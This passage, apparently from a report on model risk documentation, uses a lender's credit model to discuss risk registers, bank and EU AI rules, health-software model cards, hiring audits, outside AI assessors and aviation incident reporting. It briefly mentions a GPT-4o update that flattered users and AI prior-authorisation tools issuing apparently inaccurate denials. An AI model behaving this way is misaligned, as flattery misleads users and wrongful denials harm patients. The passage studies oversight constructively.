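| Threshold | 6% in any month |
| Owner and action | The head of credit can pause approvals in the band |
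| Loss with the monitor | About 160,000 |
| Status | Monitor running; next review in January |

The lender makes about 300 medium-risk loans a month and, based on its own costs, loses an average of 260 on each when the default rate is 15%. Repayment results would reveal the change after about 13 months and 3,900 loans, at a cost of 1,014,000. First payments fall due within a month, so the monitor could reveal it after two months and 600 loans, at a cost of 156,000. If the change has a 5% chance of happening in any year, the monitor is worth about 43,000 a year. Chance alone would push the share above 6% in only about one month in 500. These estimates assume that borrowers who default tend to miss payments early, which the head of credit should check against old loans.

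An approval record should name the version and list the evidence the approver saw, the pass marks, the results, any objections, and the reasons for overriding them. Anything the lender learns later should go in a new entry. A record of test scores alone would have left out the testers' warning about the GPT-4o update.

A postmortem gives the timeline, the number of people affected, how the team found out, the causes, and why the tests and monitors missed the problem. It should separate causes the team has confirmed from those it only suspects. It ends with a list of repairs, each with an owner and a due date. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem separated confirmed from suspected causes, but it gave the share of affected requests for only one of the three faults, so readers cannot judge how widespread the other two were.

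The six records need to use the same version numbers and case numbers. When an applicant complains about a refusal, the lender can trace the log entry to the model version, and from there to the approval record, the model card and any open risk involving the same data.

### The trouble with multiplied risk ratings

Many risk registers rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings, instead of estimating losses in money. Risks with the same score can then have very different expected losses. A lender might rate a 5% yearly chance of losing 10 million as likelihood 2 and impact 4, and a 60% yearly chance of losing 50,000 as likelihood 4 and impact 2. Both risks score 8, but the first costs an average of 500,000 a year and the second 30,000.

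The ranking can also reverse. If the common loss became almost certain, at 90%, its likelihood rating would rise to 5 and its score to 10. It would then rank above the rare loss, although it would still cost only 45,000 a year on average. This happens because the ratings only give an order, but multiplying them treats them as amounts. Going from 2 to 4 doubles the rating on either scale, but in this example it multiplies the probability by 12 and the loss by 200.

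In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed the grids of likelihood and impact behind such ratings and found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. The grids do worst when frequent risks are small and rare risks are large, and following them can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. A lender's risk register could easily fit this pattern, with many minor data errors and a few possible disasters.

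A later paper, *Improving Risk Matrices* (Levine, 2012), recommends repairing the grids with logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the probability or the loss by a fixed factor. An assessor should then add the two levels instead of multiplying them. For example, a 1% annual chance of losing 100,000 and a 0.01% annual chance of losing 10 million both have an average loss of 1,000 a year. On tenfold scales that start at 0.01% and 1,000, the first risk has levels 3 and 3, and the second has levels 1 and 5. Both sums are 6, but the products are 9 and 5.

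Better scales do not make assessors agree. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, found that people rated the same hazard very differently, even after long reflection. Duijm (2015), in *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices*, accepts that risk matrices have weaknesses but advises on their design. He also suggests a diagram with continuous scales as an alternative in some cases.

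There are practical reasons to keep simple ratings. Nobody has good data on how often a band's default rate triples, so the 5% in the register is also a judgement, and it may look more exact than it is. People without statistical training can agree on a rating in a few minutes, and when a register has 60 risks, they need a quick way to find the ones that deserve a calculation.

These are good reasons to sort risks by their ratings, but not to multiply the ratings. The lender could define each level in numbers and estimate a range for every risk with an impact of 4 or 5, however unlikely it seems. In the medium-risk row, a likelihood of 2% to 10% gives an average yearly cost of about 20,000 to 100,000 without the monitor, which is precise enough to decide whether the monitor is worth building. The register should still show the possible loss separately, because an average understates a loss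 that would bankrupt the lender.

### US bank guidance

US bank regulators publish guidance on what they consider good practice. For 15 years the main text was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. In April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Both texts rely on validation, which checks whether a model performs as expected, and on effective challenge, which is critical review by people who can get a model changed.

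| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, its limits and its key assumptions | "Adequate"; helps a bank to keep operating, track recommendations and exceptions, and fix models |
| Inventory | Banks should list models in use, in development or recently retired | Common practice is to keep information on models in use or development, enough to understand their risks singly and together |
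| Monitoring | Continuous, with a review of each model at least once a year | Frequency depends on the model, the available data and the model's importance |
| Effective challenge | Depends on incentives, competence and influence | Requires expertise, independence, and the standing to get changes made |
| Who validates | Generally staff with no part in developing or using the model and no stake in the result | Quality depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure |

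A yearly review helps catch slow faults, because somebody has to look at the model even if no monitor has raised an alarm. It also suits the lender, whose labels take a year to arrive. The agencies now let banks decide how often to review their models. For a model a bank considers immaterial, they suggest that it may be enough to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. They also accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before it is validated, if the bank tells those concerned about the model's limits and sets suitable controls. The approval record should then state those controls and the date the exception ends.

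SR 26-2 is not binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor model management leads to violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they have significant exposure to model risk. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, gives the earlier figure as $1 billion, though the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter addressed all the banks it supervised, with allowance for their size. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice to banks, also withdraws separate 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

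The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, from SR 26-2 because they considered both new and fast-changing. If the lender is a large bank, the guidance is meant for models like its statistical credit model. If the bank replaced that model with a large language model that reads applications and bank statements, the guidance would no longer apply, although the decisions and possible harm would be the same. The bank would have to choose its own controls under its general risk management.

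In November 2026 the OCC partly filled this gap with a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" for what earlier rules called artificial intelligence. It suggests classifying uses by the consequences of failure, the authority a bank gives the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may keep an inventory that links each system's usage limits to its owner and monitoring. This framework creates no enforceable requirements either.

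### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with the July 2026 changes. A lender that builds a model and uses it under its own name is both a "provider" and a "deployer", so it has the duties of both.

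High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months would be too short for the lender, because it would delete its estimates before it knew whether borrowers had repaid. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documents that financial law already requires.

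The provider must prepare technical documentation before release, keep it up to date, and keep it available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation covers the system's purpose, design choices, training data, accuracy for particular groups, risk management and planned changes, and includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The lender's model card, risk register and approval records would supply much of this. The Act also requires providers to test against measures and thresholds they set beforehand, but the lender still has to choose thresholds strict enough to stop a bad version.

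After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written monitoring plan. The original Act required the European Commission to issue a binding template for this plan, with a list of required elements, by February 2026. The amendments replaced this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the move from binding acts to guidance among the main changes. Every provider still needs a plan but will have more freedom over its contents. The guidance would be most useful if it recommended that plans include false alarm rates and detection delays as well as a list of measures.

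Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for widespread infringements and for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. While investigating, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A lender that needs to roll back quickly should therefore save an exact copy of the faulty version and its settings.

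These duties do not yet apply to the lender. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the amendments moved the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The articles on monitoring and incidents are in a different chapter, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start on the later dates. The lender's own plan is due only three months after the deadline for the Commission's guidance.

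### California and New York

Two US states have laws for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. Neither law covers a lender's credit model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. In both states, as in the EU, the deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly may report late or not at all.

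### The argument over lighter rules

The US agencies defend SR 26-2 by arguing that practices that work at one bank may not work at another with different risks. They also cite 15 years of supervisory experience and industry feedback. According to Orrick, banks and the OCC had indicated that the old guidance was applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small community banks. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI.

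The European Commission wanted to reduce administrative burdens and give companies more time to comply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, technical standards were late and companies needed more guidance, so firms complying in August 2026 would have had to guess at some details. The amendments also let companies with fewer than 750 employees and turnover of up to €150 million use a simplified form for technical documentation, as smaller firms already could.

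Critics in the United States object that regulators are stepping back just as the risks grow. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep ahead of risks from AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies that left agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

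Harker (2026), however, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have gone beyond general principles. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. A bank with less than $30 billion in assets may therefore still have to show an examiner its records.

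The case for lighter rules is strongest for minor models. A full yearly validation of a model that only sorts the lender's incoming post would waste time that validators could spend on the credit model. The case is weaker for the credit model. Effective challenge depends on the validators' standing within the bank, and a validator who wants to hold back a profitable model loses a useful argument if the bank can depart from the guidance without consequences.

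### Full logs and privacy

A full log makes faults easier to investigate, but it also gathers people's incomes, illnesses or private conversations in one place, where staff could misuse them and attackers could steal them. Morrison Foerster notes that under the OCC's framework, prompts, outputs and logs are new data that a bank may need to govern, including who can see them and when to delete them. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise.

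Checks for bias worsen the conflict, because a lender cannot compare its treatment of ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to each. The AI Act lets companies use such sensitive data to find and correct bias if no other data would work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The lender could keep a summary, such as a finding that approval rates for equally risky applicants differed by 4 percentage points between groups. But if it deleted the ethnicity data before it knew which borrowers had repaid, it could not check whether the model had been equally accurate for each group.

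The lender can reduce the conflict by recording less about who the applicants are while keeping the details of each decision. It can replace names with case numbers and store the key that links them in a separate system that few people can open. This does not make the log anonymous, since a birth date, a postcode and an income may be enough to identify someone. The lender can also set a different retention period for each kind of data. It might keep names for as long as applicants can complain, inputs and estimates until it has checked them against repayment results, and monthly totals for longer.

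A chatbot company can log the model version, server and settings for every answer but store the text of only a sample. If it handles a million conversations a day and a fault affects one in 10,000, a 1% sample will contain about one faulty conversation a day. The company may notice a striking fault within a few weeks, but it will have no copy of most conversations that users complain about unless the users submit them.

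## Whether records change later decisions

Records take time to write and can endanger privacy, so an organisation needs to know which of them are worth keeping. Event logs are plainly useful, because engineers search them whenever they investigate a fault. It is less clear whether documents written for other people to read, such as model cards and risk registers, affect what those people decide. For the lender, such a document could make a difference in five ways:

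- Noticing: while filling in a model card, a developer realises that nobody tested the model on self-employed applicants.
- Commitment: the head of credit has agreed in writing to act when the high-risk band passes 25%, and finds it harder to let 27% go by.
- Information: another bank that buys the model learns that it should not set interest rates with it.
- Outside challenge: a journalist reads a published audit and asks the lender to explain a bad figure.
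- Narrowing: managers review the risks on the register and overlook one that nobody listed.

The last effect makes decisions worse. Researchers have mostly measured what authors write and how often people download documented models, which are easier to observe than decisions.

### Effects on the people who write model cards

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tested whether a tool could make model card authors think about neglected questions. The tool, DocML, shows the card beside the programmer's code, explains what belongs in each section and warns about empty ones. Sixteen people who had built and shared models took part, eight with the tool and eight without. They spent about 20 minutes choosing between two models and completing the card, then another 20 building a new model and updating the card.

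Three of the eight people with DocML, and nobody in the other group, wrote about ethical issues such as the model's use of race and ethnicity. With groups this small, chance alone would produce such an uneven split about one time in five. The researchers had also given everyone a card that contradicted the code in three places. The group with DocML corrected 9 of its 24 errors and the other group corrected 10. The tool may have changed which subjects people mentioned, but it did not make them better at finding mistakes. The study compared what participants wrote, so it doesn't show whether anyone who wrote about race would have removed it from the model. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory study cannot measure long-term effects.

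Many authors outside the laboratory skip the sections of a model card that would require the most thought. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed the cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 it hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (43%) had a card. They searched the cards for keywords to see which sections each one contained.

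| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Authors can copy training settings from their code, but they have to run extra tests to learn a model's limits. Software can also fill in a section without the author thinking about it. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 came from templates in automated model-building tools. Even a completed limitations section may contain little information about the particular model. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of these sections included a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production". Such a warning may protect the author from blame, but readers can't learn from it what would go wrong.

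*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports even larger gaps. It compares the sections of 378 randomly sampled Hugging Face cards with the standard template. Only one card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations. About half had a heading for intended use, but 31% of all cards had that heading with nothing under it. These figures are lower partly because the method was stricter, since a keyword search can find a remark about bias anywhere in a card. Both studies describe 2022, when Hugging Face was much smaller, so they are poor guides to today's cards. They still show that a template and encouragement were not enough to make most authors examine their models' weaknesses.

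### Effects on readers and downloads

There is better evidence that a document can help its readers notice a problem. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while using it to build a model. Eleven of them also received a datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from, what it contains and how people should use it. They opened it and raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. However, an engineer who mentions a problem during a study may still use the data at work, where a deadline or a manager may matter more.

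Liang and colleagues ran a trial on Hugging Face. They chose 42 popular models that had no card, or one of at most 100 words, and a member of the team wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes to write. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as controls.

| Batch | Models given cards | Change in their downloads (95% confidence interval) | Change in controls |
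|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November 2022 | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% |
| Week of 14 November 2022 | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | Not significant |

Only the smaller batch therefore showed an effect, and it was large. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first, larger batch, because people download fewer models then. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both batches, and it affected the controls too. The smaller batch had only 16 models, so a few that happened to become popular could also explain the rise. The trial is therefore weak evidence that cards increase downloads.

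Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a card improves decisions. If a card warns that a medical model has never been tested on children, a children's hospital should not download it, so a card that improves decisions might reduce downloads. An increase could mean that people understood the models better, or only that a longer page looked more trustworthy.

Many potential readers cannot use a standard model card. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 30 people, starting with ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. One expert called the standard card "fantastic for an engineer" but doubted that it met the needs of the engineer's client. Others objected to jargon and wanted advice on what to look at and why it mattered. The researchers designed a card that lets readers enter their own sentences and see how the model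 handles particular groups. A loan officer might learn more from entering five invented applicants into a card like this than from reading that the model has an AUROC of 0.78. The researchers recorded people's opinions of the designs but did not test whether anyone made better decisions with them.

A study of decisions would have to be much larger than any of these. Suppose 10% of hospitals' purchases of predictive tools turn out badly and model cards would reduce this to 8%. By the formula used earlier for release tests, researchers would need about 3,200 purchases with cards and 3,200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The lack of proof that cards help is therefore only weak evidence that they don't. Cards may be worth writing even if they rarely help. At a wage of 60 an hour, a card that takes 40 minutes to write costs 40, so cards pay for themselves if one in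 1,000 prevents a loss of 40,000. Keeping them up to date would add to the cost.

### Commitment to a threshold

A written threshold should make it harder to change the criterion for success after seeing the results. Medical research offers some evidence of this. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after researchers began to register that outcome in advance, only two did. Registration may not explain the whole difference, because the easiest improvements in treatment may have come first. But choosing an outcome after seeing the results does make false successes more likely, just as testing many inputs for drift makes false alarms more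 likely.

The lender faces the same temptation with a release. If the new version is worse for young applicants but better overall, its supporters can argue after the test that the overall figure was always the one that mattered. A dated record of the pass marks lets an approver reject that argument, but only if someone compares the results with it. OpenAI's published specification discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o.

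### Model cards in US health software

The United States is about to end one of the few legal requirements for model cards, after less than two years. The requirement came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies software for electronic health records. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some programmes of Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals, so a requirement for certification affects nearly all of them.

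ONC (2024) created certification requirements for "decision support interventions", which include predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), developers of certified software with such a tool have had to give users 31 facts about it since January 2025. These "source attributes" cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to apply risk management to the tools. The requirements were meant to let clinical users judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe.

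In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove both requirements, as part of a plan to drop 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. The California Department of Justice (2026), which opposed the change, set out the agency's four reasons in its comments:

- Most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use the information.
- The savings and benefits that the agency had expected did not appear.
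- Other technology companies that sell similar AI to hospitals did not have to meet the requirement.
- Removing it would reduce developers' costs and encourage innovation.

ONC added that there was no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had "accessed, recorded, or modified a single source attribute". It also found no published research showing that the requirement had improved how health organisations evaluate and use AI. This is a serious objection, since staff learn nothing from a card they never open. However, the agency proposed the change less than a year after the requirement took effect, which left little time for research. The lack of public evidence also does not show that nobody used the cards. Data from software developers on how often staff opened them would have been more informative, particularly if it separated doctors from the people who choose software.

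California's evidence has gaps too. In 2022 the state's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that they generally could not see how it worked. These answers show that hospitals lacked information, but the inquiry began before model cards were required, so it cannot show that the cards solved the problem. The comments also cite a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. That result does not show whether people read the cards.

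California's stronger objection to abolishing the model card requirement was that hospitals would find it much harder to comply with a federal rule against discrimination. The rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and hospitals can use model cards to find them. California saw difficulties with the cards as a reason to revise the requirement instead of abolishing it.

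Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some said the cards were meant mainly for a hospital's procurement, governance and safety teams, who decide whether to buy a tool and later check how it performs. If so, ONC overlooked the most important readers when it remarked on busy clinicians. But the requirement applied to software developers and did not oblige hospital committees to read a card before approving a tool.

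ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026 and kept many of the criteria it had planned to drop. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the rule as significantly scaled back. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC removed 14 criteria. ONC also removed the model card requirement, although it acknowledged the value of transparency. It now considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. But many decision tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so only the nondiscrimination rule will cover them.

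The government expects the rule to save $1.55 billion in total, which includes savings from the other deleted criteria as well as from model cards. The EHR Association (2026), which represents software developers, welcomed several of the changes in general terms but was still studying the rule.

The change takes effect on 28 December 2026. After that, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract. A large hospital group can refuse to buy without them, but a small hospital may have less power to insist. Researchers could get the missing evidence by comparing hospitals that keep requiring cards with those that stop, but they would have to account for the first group probably being more careful in other ways.

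Records of actual decisions may be more informative than descriptions of a model. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI companies help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human clinicians reviewed the rest, so the reviewers reversed 58% of the cases that the AI had not approved. Government officials also used what they learned about problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials to send compliance demands to four of the six companies in the first three months. They did not announce the demands, which became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

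### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 goes further than the health rule because it makes employers publish audit results. Since July 2023, an employer that relies on an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have had the tool independently audited within the past year. It must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

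The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Suppose it selects 30% of men and 21% of women. The impact ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.70. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no pass mark, so the employer can go on using the tool unless another law forbids it. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability. A tool that rejects most older applicants could therefore have good published results, and people who focus on what the record covers could overlook the problem.

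In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not say how many of the others broke the law, because an employer might not use such a tool, or might decide that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. Employers don't have to publish that judgement, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell an exempt employer from one hiding a bad result.

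The Office of the New York State Comptroller later reviewed how the city enforced the law, in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about such tools never reached the department. Candidates also rarely know enough to complain, because they may not know that software was involved in rejecting them.

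Publication can work better if an outsider chooses whom to audit. Crisan and colleagues cite *Actionable Auditing* (2019) as evidence that public audits reduced bias at the companies they targeted. In that study, Raji and Buolamwini retested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. An earlier audit had named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. By the second test, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

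The second test has no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so it can't show how much they had improved since the first. The face-analysis audit differed from those in New York in that the companies could not decide it didn't apply to them or keep the results off their websites, and customers could compare them with competitors on the same photographs.

### Outside assessors inside AI companies

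Outsiders can test a public face-analysis program without its maker's permission, but they need an AI company's permission to examine its unreleased models or internal logs. Two leading developers have recently begun to allow this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

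| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like for METR; less for other evaluators | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports; other evaluators have more limited rights to publish | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's power over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

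Redacting a report might remove the one detail readers need to judge how serious a fault is, and delaying it might hold back a warning until after the model it concerns is released. But companies have legitimate secrets, and describing an unrepaired security flaw could help attackers. Readers could judge both practices better if each report marked every redaction and gave the date the assessors first submitted it.

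Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority, because a bank examiner's agency can order a bank to change its practices and METR has no such legal power. METR's influence depends on whether managers read its findings before a release and how they expect the public to react. It is too early to know whether these arrangements change releases. A published case of a company holding back or changing a model because of an assessor's finding would be good evidence that they do.

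### The illusion of control

Some scholars argue that records can make an organisation less safe by reassuring people who should worry. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself. An auditor could confirm that each of the lender's models has a card, an owner and a signed approval without checking whether its estimates match what borrowers do. Organisations then put effort into whatever auditors can easily check. When an audited organisation fails, people tend to call for more auditing, so the practice spreads without proof that it works.

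Helga Drummond applied a similar argument to risk registers in *MIS and illusions of control* (2011): a register can give managers the impression that they control the risks on it. For example, the lender's managers might see 60 risks, each with an owner and a green status, and conclude that the business is safe, even though green may mean only that the owner updated the row on time. They may then accept more risk than they would have without the register.

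The evidence above fits parts of this argument. New York's enforcement department checked 32 companies and recorded almost perfect compliance, which could have reassured anyone who read only its figures. Hospitals in California accepted vendors' assurances instead of running their own tests. But neither case shows that people would have been more careful without a record. A hospital might have bought the same tool without the vendor's assurance.

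The lender can measure how far its register narrows attention by checking, after each incident, whether the cause was on the register beforehand. If only two of the last ten incidents involved a listed risk, managers should spend less of their meetings reviewing the list and more looking for what is missing. They could ask loan officers what worries them, or read a random sample of complaints. The measure is biased because a listed risk that the lender controls well causes no incidents. A low share therefore doesn't prove that the register is useless, but it does show that incidents can happen even when every listed risk is under control.

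### How incident records changed aviation

The best-known answer to the sceptics comes from aviation, where specific records led to identifiable changes. In autumn 1974, the crew of a United Airlines flight approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its pilots about the misunderstanding behind the error, but the warning did not reach other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

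The Federal Aviation Administration responded by creating a national reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and others send in accounts of errors and near misses. NASA removes the names and alerts people who can fix the hazard. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, which gives staff a reason to record mistakes that nobody else saw. Because NASA doesn't enforce the rules, they also don't have to confess to the agency that could punish them.

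Accident reports also come with a duty to respond. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but it can't order anyone to follow them. By law, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation addressed to the department within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The answer must include a timetable for anything the department will adopt and reasons for anything it refuses.

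Better engines, training and navigation have also made flying safer, so incident records account for only part of the improvement. AI companies would find aviation's system harder to copy. A plane crash is obvious, but an applicant wrongly refused by a faulty model may never know. Many airlines fly the same aircraft and can use the same repair, while a fault in one company's routing software may not exist anywhere else. Anthropic's postmortems are useful to its customers and other engineers, but no outside body has to receive them, and nobody has to respond to their recommendations.

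### What makes a record matter

The cases differ in who has to read the record, what it can stop, and when someone has to look at it again.

| Record | Who has to respond | What it can stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card on Hugging Face | Nobody | Nothing | No date |
| Model card under the US health rule | No one at the hospital | Nothing at the hospital | No date for the hospital |
| New York City bias audit | The employer, if it decides that the law applies | Use of a tool with no recent audit, if the city enforces the law | Every year |
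| Test results under an FDA change plan | The manufacturer | Release of an update that fails | Before each update |
| Recommendation after a US air crash | The Secretary of Transportation | Nothing, but a refusal needs reasons | Within 90 days |

A named reader matters because otherwise reading the record may be nobody's job, even if everyone has access to it. The reader also needs the skill to understand the record and some independence from its author. The lender could give each model card to a validator who did not build the model, and require them to list the model's three most important limits in writing before approval. If the validator can't find three, either the card is inadequate or the validator hasn't read it carefully.

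The record should also be able to block a decision. For example, the lender's software could keep a model out of service until the card names an owner and a threshold and the validator has signed it. Validators could still sign without reading the card, so the lender should test them with planted errors, just as it can test approvers with faulty versions. Where a veto would be too strong, the lender can copy the rule for air crashes and require the head of credit to answer each objection in writing, though this works only if someone checks the answers.

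A card needs a review date because it can be accurate at release and wrong a year later. The lender's 12% default rate for the high-risk band came from 100 loans, and new repayment results arrive every month. If the approval expires after a year, somebody has to compare the card with those results before the lender can keep using the model.

No experiment has yet tested all three features together on AI records, so the evidence for them comes from comparing fields that differ in many other ways. The lender can gather its own evidence with little extra work by noting, for each approval, whether the card or the register changed the outcome, for example by delaying a release, restricting a use or adding a test. If a type of record has changed none of 100 decisions, it probably changes fewer than 3% of decisions in the long run. The lender can then decide whether that rate justifies the work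 and, if not, give the record to someone with more authority or stop writing it.
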